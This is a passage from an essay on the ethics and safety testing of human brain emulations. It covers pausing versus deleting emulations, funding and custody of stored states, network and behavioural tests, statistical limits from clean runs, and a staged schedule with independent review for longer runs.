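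A sleeping emulation can't ask for anything, so starting with a run under something like anaesthesia would postpone the difficulty, but might not remove it. On Marquis's account, killing someone in a temporary coma is wrong because they have a valuable future, even though they want nothing at the moment. Deleting a sleeping emulation that the team could wake might be wrong for the same reason.

### An emulation that asks for a second hour

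Suppose a donor agreed to a run of one subjective hour and died in the scan. At minute 50 the emulation is calm and says it remembers agreeing but would like to go on.

If the emulation had asked to stop, the team would have had to stop. A request for more time is harder to settle, because volunteers can leave a study whenever they like but usually can't insist that it continue. Medicine has a similar claim in the Declaration of Helsinki, which requires researchers and sponsors to plan, before a clinical trial, for participants who will still need a treatment that turns out to be beneficial and reasonably safe.

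These plans can fail. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, received an experimental brain implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to think of it as part of herself. When the company that made it ran out of money, surgeons removed it, although she had tried to keep it. Leggett survived the loss of her implant, but an emulation can't run without a computer.

The donor's consent doesn't justify deleting the emulation, because donors may change their minds about dying and can't consent to someone else's death. It doesn't justify running the emulation for a second hour either, because a good first hour is weak evidence that the next will be safe. An emulation that asks for more time knows what being an emulation is like, but it can't tell whether its synapses are slowly drifting towards a seizure.

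A pause respects the request without taking that risk. The team should raise it at minute 50, not in the last few seconds, so that the emulation has time to ask questions, leave a message for its family and say when it would want to wake up. The team should also be honest about the odds of waking it, because "We will wake you when it's safe" is a promise about what other people will do, possibly decades later.

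The emulation might refuse to be paused because it believes the pause would end its life and whoever woke later would be a copy. There are reasonable replies. Bostrom and Shulman compare becoming an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. Nagel thought that if people could be frozen without losing any conscious life, there would be no reason to pity them while they were frozen. The emulation also began as a stored file, so a donor who thought a person can't survive storage shouldn't have volunteered to wake from it.

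If the emulation still refuses, each option could wrong it. Pausing it anyway seems less bad than running it for longer than has been tested, because a damaged brain model may be beyond repair, while a paused one is unchanged. But this reasoning holds only if there is a real prospect of resuming the run. If the team already knows that nobody will resume it, pausing the emulation is effectively deleting it.

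A living donor might not want a permanent double who remembers the same marriage and knows the same passwords. That is a good reason not to start the run, and to keep the emulation away from the donor's bank account, but it is a weak justification for deleting somebody who asks to live.

Some emulations may ask for deletion instead. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* proposes a right not to be shut down against one's will, which would still allow a shutdown by choice, and Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide. An hour is a short time to make an irreversible decision, so the team could ask twice, some time apart, and have the guardian check that the emulation isn't confused or trying to please the researchers. If it still asks for deletion, storing it anyway would expose it to being woken again, which it has refused.

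The emulation's answer counts for much less if the team engineered it. Bradley and Saad discuss an example by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza in which engineers build a conscious spacecraft, Sun Probe, that delights in diving into the sun to collect data. Sun Probe believes it has chosen this mission, but its makers gave it that belief. Schwitzgebel and Garza think building it was wrong if the mission is trivial, because such a machine would lack self-respect. An emulation has the donor's values, so its wish to end may be genuine unless engineers have tuned it to agree.

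### Sandberg's emulation patients

Many early emulations may be neither healthy nor dead. Sandberg argues that if switching off a human in a certain condition would be wrong, so would switching off an emulation in the same condition. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he warns that this could leave researchers with many emulation "patients" that use a lot of resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and can teach researchers nothing more.

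The argument follows from his principle of analogy, but it doesn't forbid every shutdown. In many countries, doctors may withdraw life support from people who refuse it and from people who are permanently unconscious. An emulation in the same condition would have no stronger claim to be kept running. The harder cases are patients who are conscious, impaired and want to live, or who can't say what they want. At the talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg asked whether people should shut down or indefinitely store emulations that have rights but can't express their wishes, or whose existence isn't worth having.

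If each of 25 projects tried 40 imperfect versions of its model before finding a good one, and all the imperfect versions were conscious, there would be 1,000 patients. If computing and care cost $1 million a year for each patient, keeping them all running would cost $1 billion a year. Fear of such a bill might keep a project from starting, which would be a good outcome if the alternative is to delete the patients.

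Whether an emulation can be cured depends on the cause of the problem. A synapse that a destructive scan missed is probably lost forever. A bad learning rule is a software fault, which engineers may be able to correct in twenty years. They could change a setting in every neuron at once, which no surgeon can do, so some emulation patients would have a better chance of a cure than people with comparable brain damage.

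Starting the snapshot again on a better model might be easier than repairing the patient's current state, and it would be a very good cure on the view that only recent memories are lost. But on the view that each instance is a person, it would be like letting a sick woman die and looking after her healthy twin. Bradley and Saad make a related point about compensation: a generous gift to one person doesn't make up for stealing from another. A cure for the patient itself would have to start from its latest state and carry its memories into the repaired model.

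### Whether pausing solves the problem

Pausing works much better for emulations than anything comparable would for people. A paused emulation feels nothing, gets no worse and doesn't need anyone to watch over it. Pausing also weakens the main justification for deletion, because it stops suffering just as quickly. Bradley and Saad think the best defence of deleting Emma's copies is that, after everything else the company has done to them, continuing would be worse for them than ending. Deletion would be more merciful than pausing only if someone might later resume the run while it was still painful.

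Storage would also be fairly cheap. An emulation with 300 trillion synapses, at 10 bytes per synapse, would fill 3 petabytes (3,000 terabytes). If a terabyte of disk costs $20 and the team keeps three copies and replaces the disks every five years, the disks cost $36,000 a year. A fund that earned 3 percent a year after inflation would need $1.2 million to pay for them indefinitely. Storing all 1,000 patients would cost $36 million a year, less than 4 percent of the price of running them. The team could instead store only what had changed since the snapshot. If a run altered 1 percent of the synapses, this would cut the cost by roughly 99 percent, but losing the shared snapshot file would mean losing every patient.

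Bradley and Saad argue that saving backup copies of Emma at important moments would at best reduce wrongful destruction by increasing wrongful creation. This is a good objection to saving a new state every few minutes and possibly starting them all later. It has little force against saving one final state and resuming it once, since that creates nobody new. Bradley and Saad also ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups, and pausing alone wouldn't.

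The value of a pause depends on the chance that someone will end it. If the risk of losing every copy through bankruptcy, war or neglect is 1 percent a year, the stored state has about a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years. If the chance that someone then can and will revive the emulation properly is 30 percent, its overall chance of revival is about 18 percent. That is far better than deletion, but a team that tells an emulation it is "only being paused" would be misleading it. For most of the patients, pausing postpones the decision and passes it to people who never agreed to make it.

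### Who pays for the stored states and who guards them

For the most advanced current AIs, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest saving the full state of each instance when it ends, so that people can later revive it and give it a better existence. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 percent of the cost of running the AI on this. They add that the records could be useful for history, safety and repeating research.

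Setting aside 0.1 percent of the computing cost doesn't suit brief runs, because a ten-minute emulation takes up as much disk space as one that has run for a year but costs far less to run. If the computing for ten minutes cost $10,000, 0.1 percent would be $10. A percentage of the whole project's cost, including the scan, makes more sense. For a $1 billion project it would come to $1 million, which nearly covers the fund for one stored emulation.

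The project should pay because it chose to create the emulation, and it should pay before the run because it may not exist later. A separate trust should own the money and the disks, since a bankrupt laboratory's creditors might see a working human emulation as its most valuable asset. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data was among the assets put up for sale.

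Long-term care that relies on continuing payments can fail, as it has in cryonics. In the 1970s, a Californian organisation stored frozen bodies in a cemetery vault at Chatsworth. Some relatives stopped paying, the organisation ran short of money, and nine bodies thawed. Losing a disk that stored an emulation would attract even less attention, because there would be no decomposing body.

A stored emulation needs maintenance as well as security. Disks decay, so somebody must regularly check each copy against the others and replace any that have changed. They must also keep the program that runs the emulation and a precise description of the hardware, because a perfect file from 2060 is useless in 2110 if no machine can run it. At least one copy should be in another country, under the same shared control as the snapshot. Bostrom and Shulman warn that pirating the software of a digital mind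 can amount to kidnapping. More copies reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft, so some emulations might reasonably prefer deletion to storage.

There should also be rules for how storage ends. An independent body could review each stored emulation every ten years and ask whether a repair now exists, whether the conditions the emulation set for waking have been met, and whether anyone will look after it once it wakes. Waking it just to see whether a repair worked would be another experiment and need the same safeguards as the first run. The body should not be able to delete an emulation just because it has been in storage for a long time. If Marquis is right about people in temporary comas, an emulation that someone could still revive has as much to lose after fifty years in storage as on the day the team paused it.

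## What tests would have to show before longer runs

Pausing an emulation leaves open the option of resuming it, so someone will eventually have to decide whether an emulation may run for longer than before. The evidence would come from sustainability testing, which checks whether an emulation can keep running without failing, deteriorating or suffering, and whether anyone can guarantee its support.

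Tests would have to show five things before a longer run. The emulation's neural activity must stay stable. It must keep the donor's abilities and memories. Its experience must be tolerable, and it must still agree to continue now that it knows what being an emulation is like. Finally, it needs guaranteed support, meaning reliable hardware, money already set aside, safe custody of its stored states, and a way to stop the run that works every time. All five are necessary, because a stable and capable emulation may still be miserable, or may depend on a company that is about to run out of money.

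### Testing the network and the person

Linssen and Koene propose network tests and behavioural tests. The network tests measure the activity of the simulated neurons, including how often they fire, how the intervals between their spikes vary, how much they fire together, and how they respond to a stimulus. The behavioural tests measure what the emulated person can do.

One network test measures how much the intervals between a neuron's spikes vary. Suppose a neuron fires at 0, 20, 120, 150 and 200 milliseconds. The intervals are 20, 100, 30 and 50 milliseconds, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 31. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives about 0.6. A neuron that fires at perfectly regular intervals would score 0, and one that fires at random would score about 1. The tester repeats this for thousands of neurons and compares the results with recordings from living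 people. Counting spikes would not be enough, because a neuron that fired exactly every 50 milliseconds would have the same average rate but be abnormally regular.

Hardly any donors will have single-cell recordings of their own, so this comparison can show only that the activity is normal for a human brain. Behavioural tests have to show that the emulation resembles its own donor.

In the N-back test, letters appear one at a time, and the person presses a button whenever a letter matches the one N places earlier. With N set to 2 and the letters K, R, K, B, K, the right response is to press at the second K and the third. The person has to remember the last two letters and update them each time a new one appears. The tester counts missed matches and false presses, then raises N to make the task harder. If the donor could manage N = 3 but the emulation does well only at N = 1, the fault is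 probably in its working memory, since it can evidently see the letters and press the button.

Linssen and Koene list many other tests. In the Stroop test, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in green and have to ignore the word and name the ink colour. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how well people adapt when feedback changes. There are also questions about personal memories, which the donor could write before the scan, sealing the answers so that engineers can't adjust the model to fit them. Some questions should be about events that never happened, to check whether the emulation makes up memories, for example by describing in detail a holiday the donor never took.

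The emulation should match its donor, so a test score higher than the donor's can be a bad sign. Linssen and Koene say that a dyslexic donor's emulation should be dyslexic too.

Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no agreed set of tests exists, and that nobody knows which tests are necessary, which overlap, or what score would be good enough. Zanichelli and colleagues also say the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. Uploading may also change a person's personality and goals, which would make a later mismatch hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene therefore call even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient.

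People sometimes fake good or bad test results. An emulation that wants to go on living would have an unusually strong reason to hide its symptoms, so the tests should include checks for inconsistent answers.

They recommend comparing versions of the model that use different time steps or numerical precision, and say that such versions are easy to run. This is fine for a patch of cortex, but each version of an awake emulation is another instance that might suffer, so the team should make these comparisons before it wakes anyone.

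### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A recent fly model did very well on a behavioural test even though its brain activity was abnormal. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a model of 172,433 cells in a virtual body and let it search for odours behind walls. In runs of at most 20 seconds, it reached 95 percent of the sources, while a version with shuffled connections reached 18 percent. About two thirds of its Kenyon cells, which encode smells, fired in response to any odour, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Once activity had started, it continued without any odour.

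The fault became obvious in the flies' behaviour only when the researchers tried to teach them to avoid an odour. Flies that received the punishment signal with no odour present learned to avoid the odour just as well as flies that received both together. Reducing one class of connections to 15 percent of their original strength largely fixed this.

The brain model also contributed less to the navigation than one might infer from the 95 percent figure. A hand-written rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between left and right, and the network supplied a number for how attractive the odour was. When Minnick and colleagues disabled the mushroom body, which produces this number, and used a constant instead, the fly reached all three sources in each of 20 runs. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published odour-navigation model and also traced its success to a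 hand-written rule.

An early human emulation may have a trained component for speech, so its team should find out how well that component performs without input from a working brain. The team could feed the component scrambled signals and see whether it still holds a fluent conversation. This test doesn't require running the emulation, so it puts nobody at risk.

### Telling a bad day from a decline

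Linssen and Koene's proposal can't support a decision about longer runs unless the team also repeats the tests as subjective time passes and knows how much the donor's own scores varied from day to day.

The donor could take each test on 20 separate days before the scan. If the donor's scores on one test average 85 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, an emulation that scores 80 may just be having a bad day. A score of 70, nearly four standard deviations below the average, probably means something is wrong. A team that gives 20 different tests should expect about one result more than two standard deviations from the average even on a normal day, so one odd score calls for a retest.

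Gradual decline is much harder to detect. If the emulation's score falls by 0.2 points a day, ten daily tests won't reveal it, because ordinary variation leaves the estimated trend uncertain by about 0.44 points a day. After 30 daily tests, the uncertainty falls to about 0.08 and the decline is fairly clear, but by then the score has fallen by six points.

Practice can also hide a decline, since people tend to improve at tests they take often. If a donor is dying, illness and painkillers may lower the scores that the team uses for comparison, so donors should take the tests as early as possible.

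### What 59 clean days prove

Suppose a team completes 59 one-day runs and nothing goes wrong. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of failing, the chance of 59 clean runs is (1 − p)^59. This is about 4.8 percent when p is 5 percent, and lower when p is higher, so the team can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below 5 percent. Surgeons use the same reasoning for complications they haven't yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a shortcut: after n clean cases, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, provided n is over 30.

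Now the team wants to run the emulation for 59 days without a break. Even if the daily chance of failure never changes, the record is compatible with a chance as high as almost 5 percent a day. At that rate, the 59-day run would have about a 95 percent chance of failing.

A year is far harder. To keep the chance of failure over a year at 5 percent, the daily chance q has to satisfy

(1 − q)^365 = 0.95

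which makes q about 0.014 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the daily chance is no higher than this, the team needs n clean days, where

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Combining the two equations gives n = 365 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 21,300 days, so justifying one more subjective year would take about 58 subjective years of running without a failure.

These limits are worst cases, not forecasts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95 percent limits can backfire when people use them in further predictions, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A less pessimistic method starts by treating every possible daily failure chance as equally likely. After n clean days, the chance that the next m days are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n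 + m + 1). After 59 clean days, for example, the chance of 59 more is 60/119, or about 50 percent. By this method, the team would need 19 years of clean running, instead of 58, before the chance of failure in the next year fell to 5 percent.

### Shared faults and slow drift

Even these figures are too optimistic if all the runs start from one snapshot. A wrong setting in the model affects every instance, so 59 clean runs may provide little more evidence than one. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of observations, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between them. If r is only 0.1, the 59 runs count as about 9, and the upper limit on the daily failure chance rises from 5 percent to about 29 percent. Using several donors would help reveal faults in a particular scan, but the emulations would still share any fault in the software.

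Slow drift violates the other assumption, that every day is equally risky. For example, a faulty learning rule might strengthen some synapses by 1 percent a day, and the network might start having seizures when they reach 1.5 times their original strength. Runs of up to 40 days would then have no seizures, but every longer run would fail on day 41.

The risk could also fall with time. If most faults appear within minutes, an emulation that has been healthy for a month is safer than one that has just started. But short runs can't show whether the risk will fall or rise later.

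So relying on run time alone to justify long runs would first impose the exposure that brief runs were meant to avoid. Fifty-eight years is most of an adult life, and simulating them at the speed of the Fudan simulation would take about 7,000 years. A thousand instances could reach the same total in three subjective weeks each, but they would share the same faults, and none would test what happens after the third week.

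### How engineers handle the same problem

Aircraft makers can't test for a whole service life either. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make about a thousand test flights before certification and then tens of millions of flights in service. It suggests that regulators need enough confidence only for, say, the first six months with a small fleet, which then provide evidence for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving cars, "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage of deployment on a cautious estimate of safe operation over a limited period ahead.

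Clean test runs can justify longer ones much better if there is already good reason to believe that the design is sound. Suppose a team is 90 percent sure that its emulation has no serious fault, and that any fault it does have would be equally likely to cause a failure on each day. After 59 clean days, the chance of failure in the next 59 is at most about 2.6 percent. Counting runs alone would give a limit of 95 percent. But if a fault could have no effect until day 60, the clean days are no evidence against it and the limit goes back to 10 percent. Most of the reassurance comes from the initial 90 percent confidence, which nobody could honestly claim for a human emulation today.

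### Evidence that could raise confidence

An emulated mouse that lived for two subjective years, slept normally and kept its habits would be very good evidence that learning and homeostasis can work together for a long time. Nothing close to this exists. Schons says that the behaviour of digital animals doesn't last long, and Bossard and colleagues describe an advanced worm model as covering only one kind of behaviour. Researchers also lack long recordings to compare an emulation with. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings of brain activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan in every species they reviewed.

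A long-running mouse emulation would still be only partial evidence about human emulations. In a worked example for self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 clean tests in one setting can replace only about 120 in another, and a mouse differs from a person more than one city's roads differ from another's. The same problem arises whenever engineers repair the model, because a repair can introduce a new fault. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) concludes that an old version's clean record counts in full only if it is certain that the new version is no worse.

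How much a run shows also depends on what happens during it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for evaluating robots, recommends measuring test coverage by the abilities and risks tested, not by the number of trials. Fifty-nine quiet days in the same virtual room would show little about how an emulation copes with grief, boredom, hard study or a bad night's sleep.

Testers can also cause faults deliberately, which can show how much damage a design tolerates without the need to run it for years. Minnick and colleagues found that their fly still reached 2.5 of 3 odour sources on average after they disabled a random 20 percent of the neurons eligible for removal, but none after they disabled the 1 percent with the most synapses. *From Connection Loss to Collision* (2026) uses deliberate faults to assess how losing connections affects the behaviour of a fly-based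 network. Such tests belong in animal emulations or isolated patches of human cortex, because doing this to an awake person would be inexcusable.

Early signs of drift are probably the most useful evidence from the human emulation itself. Engineers can read the strength of every simulated synapse, so in the example of the faulty learning rule, a check that detects a 5 percent change would reveal the problem on day 5, more than a month before the seizures. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) makes a similar case for monitoring near misses, since correcting their causes can build confidence faster than accidents occur.

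This also suggests how quickly to lengthen the runs. If the team can detect drift at a third of the level that does damage, and drift builds up steadily, an emulation with no detectable drift after ten days should be safe from that fault until at least day 30. The argument fails if drift speeds up, if damage comes without warning, or if the team is measuring the wrong thing. Ordinary learning changes synapses too, so the team has to know what healthy change looks like.

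### Testing the pause and the support

The team must show that pausing works if it is to be the safe way out of a run. One test is to save a network's state at minute five, let the network run to minute six, then load the saved state on a second machine and replay that minute exactly. The two results should be identical. Any difference means the saved file is missing something or the machines don't compute the same way. The replay repeats a minute of experience, so the team should run this test on parts of a brain before relying on pausing for a person.

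The team should also cut the power without warning and check how much is missing from the backup. Linssen and Koene expect operators to save backups at different intervals depending on what the customer pays. An emulation backed up once a day could lose up to a day of its life in a crash.

They also warn of "operator lock-in", where a model depends so heavily on specialised hardware that it can't be moved to another operator. A promise of long-term support is weak if only one company's machines can run the emulation, so the team should move a test network to a second operator and run it there. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom, so tests must also show that an attacker can't disable the stop command.

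### A possible sequence of runs

The scheme below is illustrative, and every number in it is a guess that better evidence should replace. The limits apply to an instance's total subjective time since it started from the snapshot, because pausing doesn't remove drift.

| Stage | Time limit | Conditions for starting | Additional reason to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | 10 seconds, then 1 minute | Mouse emulations stable for a year; pause, restart and stop command tested; money and custody in place | Signs of waking |
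| First waking | 10 seconds, then 1 minute, then 10 | Normal sleep-like activity | No response for 30 seconds |
| Conversation | 30 minutes, then 1 hour | It understands its situation and agrees to continue | Confusion that lasts more than a minute |
| First day | 3 hours, then 8, then 24 | Test scores within the donor's range; a successful restart after a pause | Unable to sleep, or forgets the morning by evening |
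| First month | 3 days, then 9, then 27 | No detectable drift; scores not declining | Drift above a third of the damaging level |
| Longer | 81 days, then 243, then 729 | Funding for as long as it may live; a second operator ready | Loss of the second operator or the reserve fund |

At every stage, the run halts if the emulation asks to stop and confirms it, shows seizure-like activity or signs of severe distress, or scores outside the donor's range on both a test and its retest. It also halts if a backup fails. A halt normally means a pause, and the next run can't be longer until the team has explained what happened.

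The early steps are large because the runs are so short that a tenfold increase adds only minutes. From the first day on, each limit is three times the last, so six extensions take the emulation from one day to two years. This is much faster than collecting 58 years of clean running, but it gives a weaker guarantee. If each of the six reviews had a 3 percent chance of missing a serious fault, the chance of missing at least one would be about 17 percent. The scheme mainly limits how long an emulation could deteriorate before anyone noticed.

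### Who should decide on an extension

The laboratory shouldn't decide alone whether to extend a run, because a longer run brings it more data, money and fame. A reasonable rule would let the laboratory propose an extension but require agreement from the emulation, its guardian and an independent panel that includes neuroscientists, a doctor and a statistician. Large drug trials have similar panels, which review results during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

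A longer run requires the emulation's agreement, but that isn't enough, because the emulation may not notice a slow change in its own synapses. Continued enthusiasm is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic anyway. If the donor set a limit of ten minutes and the emulation clearly wants longer, its wishes should count for more than the donor's, but the donor's limit should still apply to any new instance.

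The panel should set the pass marks before each run. Minnick and colleagues did this for the tests of their fly's neural pathways, and they reported a miss when the effect of one steering neuron fell 0.004 spikes per second short of its threshold. An emulation team will be under much more pressure to round up. The team must also report every run that crashed. Minnick and colleagues left crashed runs out of some averages but said how many there were. That is reasonable in a study of navigation, but crashes are the main result when a study tests whether an emulation can keep running.

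Requiring the panel to agree unanimously biases it towards refusal. People would blame panel members if an extension went badly, but probably not if an emulation that could have lived happily spent forty years in storage. The panel should therefore have to give reasons for each refusal, say what evidence would change its mind, and set a date for reviewing the case.
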